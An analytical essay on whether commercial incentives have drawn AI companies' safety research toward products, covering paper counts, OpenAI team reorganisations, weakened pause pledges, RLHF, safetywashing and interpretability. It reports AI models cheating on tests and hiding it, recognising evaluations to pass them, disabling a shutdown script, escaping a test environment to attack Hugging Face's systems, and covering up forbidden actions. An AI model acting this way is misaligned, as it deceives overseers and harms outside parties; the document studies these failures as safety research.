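*Whose Safety?* (2026) goes beyond March 2025, tracking papers accepted at AI conferences through 2025, from universities as well as companies. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5 to 6.4 percent of all accepted papers. They overtook papers on AI ethics, whose share stayed between 5 and 7 percent. This is evidence against the idea that safety research has displaced ethics research across the field. But safety research seems to have brought little attention to external harms involving race, which interest ethics researchers. Only 30 of the 3,307 safety and ethics papers at the four machine-learning conferences that publish most safety research focused on race.

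*Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition of safety and finds that safety papers at leading conferences rose from about 600 (9 percent) in 2022 to more than 2,000 (12 percent) in 2025. The two studies' estimates of the level differ by a factor of two because they define safety differently, but both show growth. *Brainrot* also argues that researchers overlook addiction and deskilling, the loss of abilities that people hand over to AI. If it is right, one gap that Strauss and colleagues found in company research also exists at universities, so companies' commercial caution can't fully explain it.

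The evidence on individual companies is thinner. In the forum post *How much of AI labs research is safety*, Lennart Finke used a Google model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers. The share classified as safety rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that the count had missed a separate website where Anthropic puts many of its safety posts, and Finke agreed that the count needed revising. Another commenter objected that companies publish so little about improving their best models that outsiders can't work out what fraction of their research is on safety.

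The number of papers avoids that problem, because it does not depend on how much other research a company hides. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists company publications that might plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from AI. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on such risks. These are its figures for the four American companies with the most papers:

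| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 22 | 39 | 39 | 23 |

The total has not fallen. At the pace of the first five months, these companies would publish about 55 such papers in 2026. In 2025, Anthropic's growth made up for declines at other companies. DeepMind's papers fell from 13 to 9 over two years, which may reflect its stricter publication rules rather than less research. The figures are small and depend on judgement about which papers to include. The person who made the list stopped in July 2025 and the institute's staff continued it, so part of any later change may come from the change in compilers. The index found no such papers from xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral.

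These companies have grown, so a steady number of safety papers could still mean that a smaller share of their effort goes to safety. But there is little evidence here for the strongest version of the displacement view, in which safety research shrinks as sales rise.

### What happened to OpenAI's safety teams

The reports about safety teams are more worrying, and most concern OpenAI. In July 2023 OpenAI created the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". People familiar with the team told Fortune that it never received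 the promised computing power.

AGI Readiness, a smaller team, advised on how well prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI with human-level abilities. Its head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024, saying that neither OpenAI nor the world was ready and that he wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI reassigned the rest of the team. It had created another group, Mission Alignment, in September 2024, and disbanded it in February 2026. Mission Alignment mainly explained the company's purpose to staff and the public, so its closure is weak evidence about research priorities.

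In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations under Mia Glaese, who became vice-president of research and safety. Stan (2026) notes in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that this was the second such arrangement in less than two years. Johannes Heidecke left after two years running safety systems, and Saachi Jain took over temporarily.

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about what happened to OpenAI's Preparedness team. Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026) reports that OpenAI created the team in October 2023 to assess catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, as part of an effort to cut secondary projects and concentrate on its main business. Weeks earlier,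 OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI that improves itself all reported to Jain. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) points out that this is close to what the newspaper had described, with the work divided by subject among senior staff. Constantin first published the story without asking OpenAI for comment, and later acknowledged that this was a mistake. Nobody seems to have lost a job. The dispute is partly about whether three groups that report to one person are still a team, and partly about whether anyone still considers the risks together.

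Superalignment is the best evidence of drift among these cases, because Leike, one of the team's leaders, said that products had taken priority, and the team reportedly didn't get the resources it was promised. Leike had just resigned in frustration, which may have affected his account, but he was also in a position to know. The later changes are harder to interpret. Safety researchers who work alongside product researchers may see new models sooner and have more influence on how the company builds them. But a manager responsible for both kinds of research will tend to favour whichever is easier to measure, if Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument about rewarding two tasks applies here.

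ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) lists OpenAI's chief revenue officer and former chief operating officer among those leaving, along with the heads of safety and ethics. The departures may therefore simply reflect instability at the company. News outlets also report team closures more than continuing work. In its reply to the index's survey, OpenAI listed groups working on interpretability, oversight, tests of dangerous capabilities and models that scheme against their users.

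### How companies weakened their promises to pause

Anthropic's main change was to drop a commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training or delay release whenever its models became too capable for the safety measures it had ready. Under the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay as needed only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

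The company argued that the risk of catastrophe depends on what several developers do, and that strong precautions by one developer alone could be counterproductive. A developer that stops may hand the lead to others who take less care. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and it made the promise anyway. By 2026 a pause would have cost it far more. ETV Bharat reports that its annual revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $47 billion in May 2026. Anthropic may also have learned something in the meantime, namely that its rivals were not going to match a firm promise. The Future of Life Institute's index records similar retreats at three of them:

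| Company | Earlier promise | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause or delay whenever safety measures fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while it has a significant lead |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated medium risk or lower after safeguards | Halt development at the critical level, but possibly adjust its rules if a rival releases a risky model without similar safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Put development or release on hold | No such promise |
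| Meta | Stop development at the critical level, and do not release at the high level | Develop or release with safeguards |

Anthropic and OpenAI now say they would support a slowdown or pause if leading companies in several countries, including China, agreed to verifiable terms, but neither offers to slow down first. This fits a race in which each company would like everyone to slow down but fears doing so alone.

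Weakening a promise to pause can remove a commercial reason to fund safety research, even though it doesn't directly change what anyone studies. Suppose a company must hold back a new model until it has adequate safeguards, and each month of delay costs $1 billion in sales. Hiring 100 more safety researchers for $100 million a year is worth it if they shorten the delay by even one month. If the company can release the model without adequate safeguards, those researchers no longer save it any sales. A binding promise to pause therefore gives the company a financial reason to fund research on external harm, much as legal liability does.

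Two of the experts who graded companies for the Future of Life Institute sharply criticised the industry. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, acknowledged that it does some good safety work, but said companies had backed away from commitments to release new systems only with suitable safety measures. David Krueger of the University of Montreal called their lack of progress on credible safety plans "scandalous", though he welcomed their executives' recent talk of coordinating a pause. Both were judging promises and plans, so their criticism doesn't show whether the companies' researchers have changed what they study.

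Seven outside experts, including Russell and Krueger, graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and DeepMind a C, and three companies failed. Anthropic's and DeepMind's scores barely changed from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). On a scale that goes up to 4.3, Anthropic went from 2.67 to 2.66 and DeepMind from 2.08 to 2.01. Meta rose from 1.10 to 1.32, while xAI dropped from 1.17 to 0.65.

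These grades are only loosely related to drift, because most of the indicators concern policies and practices rather than research. The institute also added two indicators between the editions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that several panel members are prominent critics who share the institute's worries about advanced AI. Mistral, which came last, complained that the index penalises open models, which let customers build in their own safety controls. Such a panel might mark companies harshly, but that would not explain why the leaders' scores stayed almost the same while their promises weakened.

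### Evidence that safety still costs companies something

Giving up sales for safety is better evidence of a company's priorities than saying that safety matters. The clearest recent example is Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model that found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software and could write working attacks without human guidance. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos and did not release Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to the public until June 2026. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended. Keeping the strongest model off the open market probably cost Anthropic money, although a harmful release could have cost it more through lawsuits and lost trust.

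Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract because it refused to allow unrestricted use of its model, objecting to autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans. The people it was trying to protect were not its customers, so this is a counterexample to the idea that companies ignore harm to outsiders when money is at stake. But all four companies that weakened their promises to pause had once banned military uses of their models, and all have since sought defence work.

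The companies also publish some findings that have no obvious commercial benefit. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write in their reasoning, since this might teach them to hide their intentions. In May 2026 it reported that it had accidentally done so when training some released models. It fixed the problem and found no clear evidence that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. A company that cared only about appearances might not have disclosed the mistake, but the reassuring results made it easier to admit.

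Anthropic took on new duties when it dropped its promise to pause. It publishes reports on the risks of its models, and an outside reviewer must examine any report that covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information. The reviewer must assess both the analysis and Anthropic's reasons for withholding information. These duties could give outsiders more information about risk than the old policy did, but they don't oblige Anthropic to stop if the reviewer is alarmed.

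Spending on outside research is easier to measure, and it varies enormously:

- OpenAI committed $7.5 million in February 2026 to a fund for independent alignment research that the UK AI Security Institute had created. At the revenue ETV Bharat reports for the end of 2025, $24 billion a year, the company earned that much in less than three hours.
- Google DeepMind's safety research fund distributes $5 million to $15 million a year.
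- The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit linked to the company, has promised to invest at least $1 billion within a year. Making society more resilient to AI is one of its main aims, but the money also covers health research, so the safety share could be large or small.

OpenAI has also begun to fill one of the gaps that Strauss and colleagues found. It now tests new models in long simulated conversations for signs that they encourage self-harm or emotional dependence. It also set aside $2 million for outside research on AI and mental health and received more than 1,000 applications. By then, families had filed a growing number of lawsuits blaming chatbots for suicides. The timing fits the argument that liability can make a company study harm it would otherwise neglect, although public criticism or concern for users could have produced the same response. The count by Strauss and colleagues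 ended in March 2025, so it does not include this change.

### Figures that would separate reorganisation from decline

Companies could settle much of this argument by publishing a few numbers, starting with how many people work on safety. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical staff worked mainly on safety research, and of the five that returned its survey, only Z.ai gave a figure. It reported more than ten, all working on immediate product safety. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that everyone focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but called the estimate rough.

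A useful headcount would track what people work on before and after a reorganisation. Suppose a company disbands a team of 30 who study catastrophic risks. If all 30 are still studying those risks a year later, only the organisation chart has changed. But if 20 now work on making the company's chatbot refuse fewer harmless requests, the number studying catastrophic risks has fallen by two thirds, even if the company still calls all 30 safety staff.

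Researchers without enough computing power can't run experiments on the largest models. Superalignment was promised a share, but outsiders learned only through leaks that the company had reportedly not delivered it. If companies published the share of computing power they spend on safety, they would need to define it strictly, because a company could easily reach 20 percent by counting the training that makes its products polite and helpful. The computing power spent on experiments that don't directly improve a product would be a more revealing figure.

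The power to stop a release is harder to measure. The index says it is unclear who at DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives, and recommends that OpenAI's leaders give up the power to overrule their Safety Advisory Group. A record with no vetoes could mean that the safety staff were powerless, or that they fixed every problem early. It would help to know how often they recommended a delay and how often the company agreed. If leaders accepted nine of ten recommendations one year and three of ten two years later, the safety staff would have lost influence, even if their number had doubled.

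## Does safety research that improves products also reduce the risks it was meant for?

A safety team can keep its name, staff and money while its work moves toward what customers value, so this kind of drift would not show up in headcounts or computing budgets. A team that set out to keep powerful AI under human control may end up making a chatbot more pleasant to use, and sincerely call both alignment. The main example is a training method that began as safety research and then helped make chatbots worth paying for.

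### How people's ratings train a model

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, making it more likely to repeat actions that earn a high numerical reward. Somebody has to write the rule that sets the reward, and programs often satisfy the rule without doing what its author wanted. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game that rewarded players for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets each time they reappeared. It scored higher than human players this way, even though its boat caught fire and never finished the race.

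Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, replaced the written rule with people's judgement. They taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in a formula but easy to recognise. The method is now known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. For a chatbot it works roughly like this:

1. The chatbot writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one.
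2. A second program, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score answers. If answer A scores *r*ᴬ and answer B scores *r*ᴮ, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*ᴮ − *r*ᴬ)). A lead of one point means a 73 percent chance, and a lead of three points means 95 percent.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour.

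The reward model lets a limited number of human choices guide a huge number of practice answers. But it learns what looks good to the raters, which may differ from what is good. OpenAI saw this at the start, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp it.

### From a safety project to a product

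Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He expected the simplest workable plans for alignment to have people judge a model's actions, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and train it toward the ones they approve of. He also expected simple versions to have two problems: consequences are hard to judge, and a model might behave well until it was too late to stop it. Before 2017, most researchers he talked to had little interest in these problems because they thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He built the simple version partly to get people working on these problems.

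An early attempt with language models in 2017 did not look promising enough to expand. A larger OpenAI team under Geoffrey Irving finished its first language-model project in 2019. Christiano then took over the team, which refined the method until it seemed ready for production. Some members began applying the method to OpenAI's products, and that effort grew into a separate team. Christiano left in early 2021 to return to theory.

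Nobody had to stop caring about safety for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to become a product, because customers liked what it did. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with RLHF to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT was released within the year. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) credits RLHF with enabling the rollout of modern chatbots.

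Christiano defended work on RLHF mainly because researchers can learn how a training method fails by building it, instead of arguing about it for years. More ambitious proposals also use the same components as RLHF. In debate, for example, AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can spot errors neither would admit to. But Christiano wanted researchers to show that their work addressed an important failure, and he did not count every improvement to RLHF as safety research.

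### How much the method sped up commercial AI

A critic who replied to the post argued that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling chatbots. It had been hard to stop earlier chatbots from saying offensive things, and in the critic's view RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. ChatGPT then set off a race between Google and Microsoft, which the critic estimated had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in making AI more capable.

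Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how good language models had become. He thought training on well-written sample conversations would have worked about as well.

Two OpenAI models released before ChatGPT offer a partial test. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on sample answers and on outputs that reviewers had rated highly, and trained text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano said side-by-side comparisons showed a real but modest difference. The models' training data may also have differed, so RLHF may not explain all of the difference. The critic instead cited Sydney, the erratic chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in early 2023, as an example of what companies would have had to sell without RLHF. But the belief that Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF came from an outsider's guess.

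Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they put numbers on their claims. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be $200 billion to $500 billion, so $10 billion would add 2 to 5 percent. Christiano could accept that figure, and guessed that it might bring advanced AI forward by one or two weeks. The critic thought each of these dollars would speed up AI three to five times as much as the average dollar invested in AI, which would mean three to ten weeks by Christiano's conversion. These estimates multiply several guesses together, but they suggest that the two disagreed about weeks or months rather than decades.

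Another commenter put the objection as a dilemma. If companies would have developed RLHF anyway, safety researchers achieved little by doing it for them, and if not, the researchers are responsible for the acceleration. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or differently, matters even if it would have happened eventually. That seems right, but it also applies to the costs. If the method arrives a year earlier, product teams have an extra year to sell it while safety researchers study its faults, so the work was worth doing only if the researchers used that time well.

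### Models that game their grading

Christiano's recent lectures are not encouraging on that point. In Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them (*One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He had joined the OpenAI Foundation's board two months earlier but was speaking for himself. He said any figure for the risk would be subjective. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three (Infobae, *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto*, 2026).

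He starts from the problem seen in the boat race. Training produces models that pursue high scores, and they increasingly cheat to get them. Developers can penalise cheating, but models sometimes respond by hiding it.

An example with invented scores shows why. Suppose a coding agent that cannot fix a fault earns 2 points for admitting it, 10 points for a fake fix that the grader misses, and none for a fake that the grader catches. If the grader catches 90 percent of fakes, a fake earns 1 point on average, so honesty scores higher. But if the agent finds a way to disguise its fakes so that the grader catches only 50 percent, a fake earns 5 points on average. Training will then favour disguised fakes, and customers who check no more carefully than the grader will be satisfied with the product.

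Christiano's main example was the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. According to Infobae, he described agents that cheated on a security test to get a good mark and tampered with records. Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano* reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that roughly 700 took part in the attack.

RLHF is only partly to blame for this kind of behaviour. Developers now also reward agents through automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, which don't require a person to look at the work. The warning is also consistent with Christiano's 2023 defence, in which he expected simple methods to fail, but it weakens the hope that better methods would arrive in time. In *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises an interview in which Christiano said that better graders would help for the next few generations of models,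 but that no single current approach had better than even odds of controlling a superintelligent one. The part of the plan that made products better arrived years ago. The other parts may have lagged because commercial priorities drew attention away from them, or just because they are harder.

Companies have a commercial reason to reduce the cheating that customers can see, and the leading ones have made progress. The start-up Gray Swan tested how often agents cheat in 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8 percent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated 4.1 percent of the time, while models from several other developers cheated at least 10 percent of the time. These results support the view that commercial work helps safety. But even at the lowest rate, an agent with 500 chances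 to cheat in a day would cheat about four times, and the benchmark can count only the cheating that its makers know how to detect.

### Safety tests that measured capability

A rising score on a safety test may be little evidence of improved safety if the test mostly rewards general ability. Safetywashing means presenting an AI system's general improvement as progress on safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) proposed a way to check for it.

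They gave each model in a large set a capability score, which was a weighted average of its results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. They chose the weights that best captured the differences between the models. They then used a rank correlation to measure how closely each safety test's ranking of the models matched the ranking by capability score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. If two rankings of five models are identical except that the top two models swap places, the correlation is 0.9.

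Scores on several popular safety tests had correlations of around 0.8 with capability. These included a test of moral judgement, a test of conversational ability that researchers had used to measure alignment, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores on tests of social bias and of resistance to users' attempts to bypass safeguards correlated less strongly with capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models got worse safety scores because they knew more.

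A high correlation between a safety property and general capability suggests that the property would have improved without safety researchers, because companies were already paying for more capable models. The improvement can still be valuable, as it is when a model repeats fewer falsehoods. A low correlation doesn't by itself show that a test measures safety, since random scores would also correlate poorly with capability.

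The models and most of the tests in the 2024 study are now old, but later results are relevant to its argument. Digital Magazin's *Alignment sofort automatisiert* describes an Anthropic project from August 2026 in which Claude searched the literature for remedies for ten kinds of misbehaviour, tried training methods and kept the ones that worked. Scores improved on all ten benchmarks, and the models lost no general ability. Because Claude trained against each fault separately, a rise in capability alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But each remedy was tested only on the benchmark for its own fault, so the result does not show that the models would behave better elsewhere.

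A more serious problem is that capable models can tell when they are being tested. Anthropic's usual alignment tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misbehaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that the model had become better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action to pass them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted the pattern of internal activity linked to that recognition, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 percent, so greater capability had improved the safety score without making the model safer.

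Outsiders rarely check such claims. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside attack on its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations. The sample is tiny and only one person classified the papers, but Navaie calculates that the true share of papers citing such checks is unlikely to exceed 28 percent.

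### Why interpretability became more practical

The Sonnet result came from interpretability research. Nanda and colleagues' team at DeepMind shifted from full reverse-engineering to practical tasks in 2025, and Anthropic's team has now made the same shift.

DeepMind's researchers were disappointed with the *sparse autoencoder*, a tool they had spent much of 2024 working on. It is a second network that redescribes a model's activity as a long list of possible concepts, only a few of which are active at once. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately this description reproduced the original activity, but they could not tell how useful an improvement in accuracy was. When they tried the tool on specific tasks, it often did worse than simpler methods. For example, they had expected detectors built on it to work better on unfamiliar data, but this mostly turned out to be false.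 The tool was still good at finding things nobody had thought to look for.

They now start with the simplest method that might work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, they read its written reasoning before trying anything more elaborate. The model seemed confused about whether to put finishing its maths problems or allowing the shutdown first. Once the instructions said that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

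In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output may reveal less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models. Another reason is that Claude and other models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and researchers need to find out why.

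These reasons mostly concern research findings rather than markets, and people with nothing to sell noticed the same disappointments. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recalls that by 2024 and 2025, different teams were producing different maps of the same model, and that a feature labelled "God" might respond to text with no connection to religion. Customers probably didn't request the teams' new tasks either, since few people who buy a coding assistant ask whether it has a hidden goal.

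Commercial interest is easier to see in investigations of attacks, because a company whose model has broken into somebody's computer needs an explanation for the victim, the public and possibly a court. Concern about liability therefore leads companies to fund research on harm to outsiders.

Urgency also pushes the teams toward short-term research. Nanda and colleagues favor research that could produce results within two to five years because they think AI with human-level abilities could arrive by then. Their reason is principled, but slow research still loses out, as prevention trials did in cancer research. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the related criticism that if interpretability has to beat simpler methods on a practical task, only work that improves the score will survive, and work that explains the model may disappear. DeepMind's team acknowledges part of this danger,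 giving the example of a lie detector that would do well on a benchmark but miss real deception because it catches only models that write down their intention to lie.

### A start-up returns to the ambitious question

Commerce does not seem to simply push researchers away from basic questions, because someone at a start-up is pursuing the most ambitious one. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued that the field had misread its early evidence. Most researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same artificial neurons, but Cammarata's preliminary checks of one open model, Qwen3-32B, suggested that roughly 90 percent of its neurons' responses have one main job.

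In *I Can See Everything*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz calls this good work but thinks the excitement was excessive, partly because the jump to 90 percent was not a like-for-like comparison. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* welcomes the result but warns that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about neurons but wrong about what follows. If the finding holds up, DeepMind and Anthropic may have turned away from full understanding just as it became easier. A team guided by research findings should then reconsider, so whether these two do would be a good test of the reasons they gave.

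Companies such as Goodfire and Gray Swan also change the economics of safety research by selling knowledge of some hazards. A bank that plans to let AI agents handle payments would pay to learn how often they cheat. It has much less reason to pay for evidence that a model might, years later, help to overpower a government. Firms that sell to AI developers also have an incentive to find fewer embarrassing faults, since a developer may not renew its contract with a company that keeps finding them. Start-ups can therefore expand the market for safety research, but probably most for the hazards that already worry buyers.

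### When good behaviour carries over

The best recent evidence that product-minded training can reduce other risks comes from Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Advising a person is quite different from resisting temptation, so the training seems to have changed something more general than the answers it covered. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, and on stories in which AI systems behave well, also helped.

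Customers value sensible advice. If improving a model's advice also makes the model less likely to misbehave on its own initiative, a company can improve its product and reduce a hazard with the same work, as the support view predicts.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training models directly on cases like those in the test improved their test scores but not their results in separate audits. A company that looked only at the test would have thought the two approaches similar. The experiments used older models, and newer ones are better at recognising tests. Carry-over evidently happens, but nobody can yet rely on it. Seven months after the study, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

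### Two questions to ask about a safety project

To tell whether a project has drifted, a reader can ask whether anyone would still fund it if it did not improve the product, and whether it addresses failures that users would not notice. The answers below are judgements, and others may disagree with some of them.

| Project | Funded without a product benefit? | Aimed at failures users would miss? |
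|---|---|---|
| RLHF in 2017 | Yes, since there was no chatbot to improve | Only as a first step |
| RLHF to make a chatbot more helpful | Probably not | No |
| Reducing cheating by coding agents | Some of it | Some of it |
| Detecting reasoning that a model does not write down | Probably | Yes |

The first two rows describe the same method, but their answers differ because its purpose changed. A count of papers by topic can therefore miss the change. A project with a poor answer in the middle column can still be useful. Work on cheating agents reduces real harm, and customers will keep paying for it. But the money may stop once customers no longer notice the cheating, and the cheating that remains by then will be well hidden.

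The funding question is hypothetical, so the best evidence is what a company does when safety and sales conflict. In December 2026, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security projects, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. That is a commercial sacrifice, though some of the security work also protects the company's trade secrets.

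Researchers can plant failures in a model to test whether a safety method catches the ones users wouldn't notice. In one kind of experiment, a team trains a model to have a hidden goal, and a second team has to find the goal without being told what it is. The results need separate scores for obvious and hidden failures. Suppose researchers plant 100 failures, 60 that an ordinary user would notice and 40 that no user would. A method that finds 57 of the obvious failures and 4 of the hidden ones has caught 61 percent overall but only 10 percent of the hidden ones.

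## Which rules and funding keep research on questions without a market

If money and rules can pull research toward products, different money and rules should be able to keep some of it on questions without a market. People in medicine and genetics have tried this for decades. Most of their arrangements govern studies that somebody has already decided to do, and only a few pay for studies that nobody would otherwise do.

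### Naming the outcome before the trial

A trial of a heart drug may measure many outcomes, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. Suppose the drug does nothing, and researchers check 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5 percent chance of showing a benefit by luck. They have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one apparent benefit, and can then write their paper about it.

A public registry makes it harder for researchers to switch a trial's outcomes unnoticed. A 1997 American law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public website where researchers describe a trial and name its primary outcome, the main measure they will use to judge the treatment. Many leading medical journals later made advance registration a condition of publication. Anyone can now check a paper's outcomes against its registry entry.

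*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were registered in advance, 17 (57 percent) reported a benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were registered, only two (8 percent) did. Twelve of those 25 found a benefit on some other heart-related measure. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main result, 12 to 14 of the later trials would have looked successful, a share close to that of the earlier trials.

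Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About 60 percent of trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later trials did not face tougher comparisons. Drug companies contributed money or medicines to 23 of the later trials, but that should have made positive results more common. Better ordinary care for heart patients is harder to rule out, because it leaves less room for a new treatment to improve results. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80 percent of the later trials, while outside researchers had started most of the earlier ones.

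The choice of measure cannot explain most of the fall in the share of trials reporting a benefit. Many early trials on their list measured blood pressure or the state of an artery, which may be easier to improve than survival. But about half of the early trials that counted deaths, strokes or heart attacks also reported a benefit, compared with one of about 20 later ones.

Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the change, and other comparisons of registered and unregistered trials have had conflicting results. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* found favourable results in 89 percent of unregistered trials and 64 percent of registered ones, though only 35 of the trials were unregistered. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of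 cancer drugs favoured the new drug as often as unregistered ones.

A stricter system, the registered report, has produced a clearer difference in parapsychology. The journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone has results. The paper *Registered reports* found that 8.4 percent of the statistical tests in such reports were significant, compared with 28.4 percent in ordinary papers. Registration probably reduces favorable results, but it is uncertain by how much in medicine.

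Registering a trial requires some paperwork and makes it harder for researchers to change their plans. It is a larger burden for sponsors whose products turn out not to work, but disappointing results can be very valuable to everyone else. Kaplan and Irvin cite an estimate that the Women's Health Initiative, which included a trial that found hormone treatment harmful, returned about $140 for every dollar spent.

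Registration would constrain technology companies less, because a company can run an experiment privately and then register a version it expects to give a favorable result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a registered collaboration between Meta and academics on the 2020 US election, in which the researchers disclosed three dozen departures from one study's plan. The journal's reviewers did not know that Meta had also introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content during the study period. A useful registry would have to include every experiment on users from the start, even those the company never publishes, but it still would not make anyone study awkward questions.

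### How the genome project got laboratories to share

In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials from the Human Genome Project met in Bermuda. American rules then allowed the project's laboratories to keep new data private for six months. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who had mapped the DNA of a nematode worm, wanted data released daily. Under the resulting Bermuda Principles, laboratories would post stretches of human DNA longer than 1,000 letters as soon as they had assembled them, preferably every day, and send finished sequences to public databases immediately.

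Daily release of DNA sequences helped laboratories avoid duplicating work and blocked some patents, since nobody can patent what is already public. *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project* describes a pledge not to seek patents, but Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) show in *The Bermuda Triangle* that the scientists specifically opposed patents on raw sequences of unknown function, and that many welcomed patents on later inventions.

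Some leading scientists objected to daily release. Maynard Olson, who had mapped yeast DNA, boycotted the meeting because he thought laboratories needed time to check their data. Craig Venter, who later founded Celera, also objected.

Funding did the most to make laboratories comply. The NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing, and both made rapid release a condition of their grants in 1996. Under a system that one American official called "punishment by public humiliation", laboratories also had to declare which regions they planned to sequence, and the group compared these plans with what each had delivered. From 1997 a laboratory could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before.

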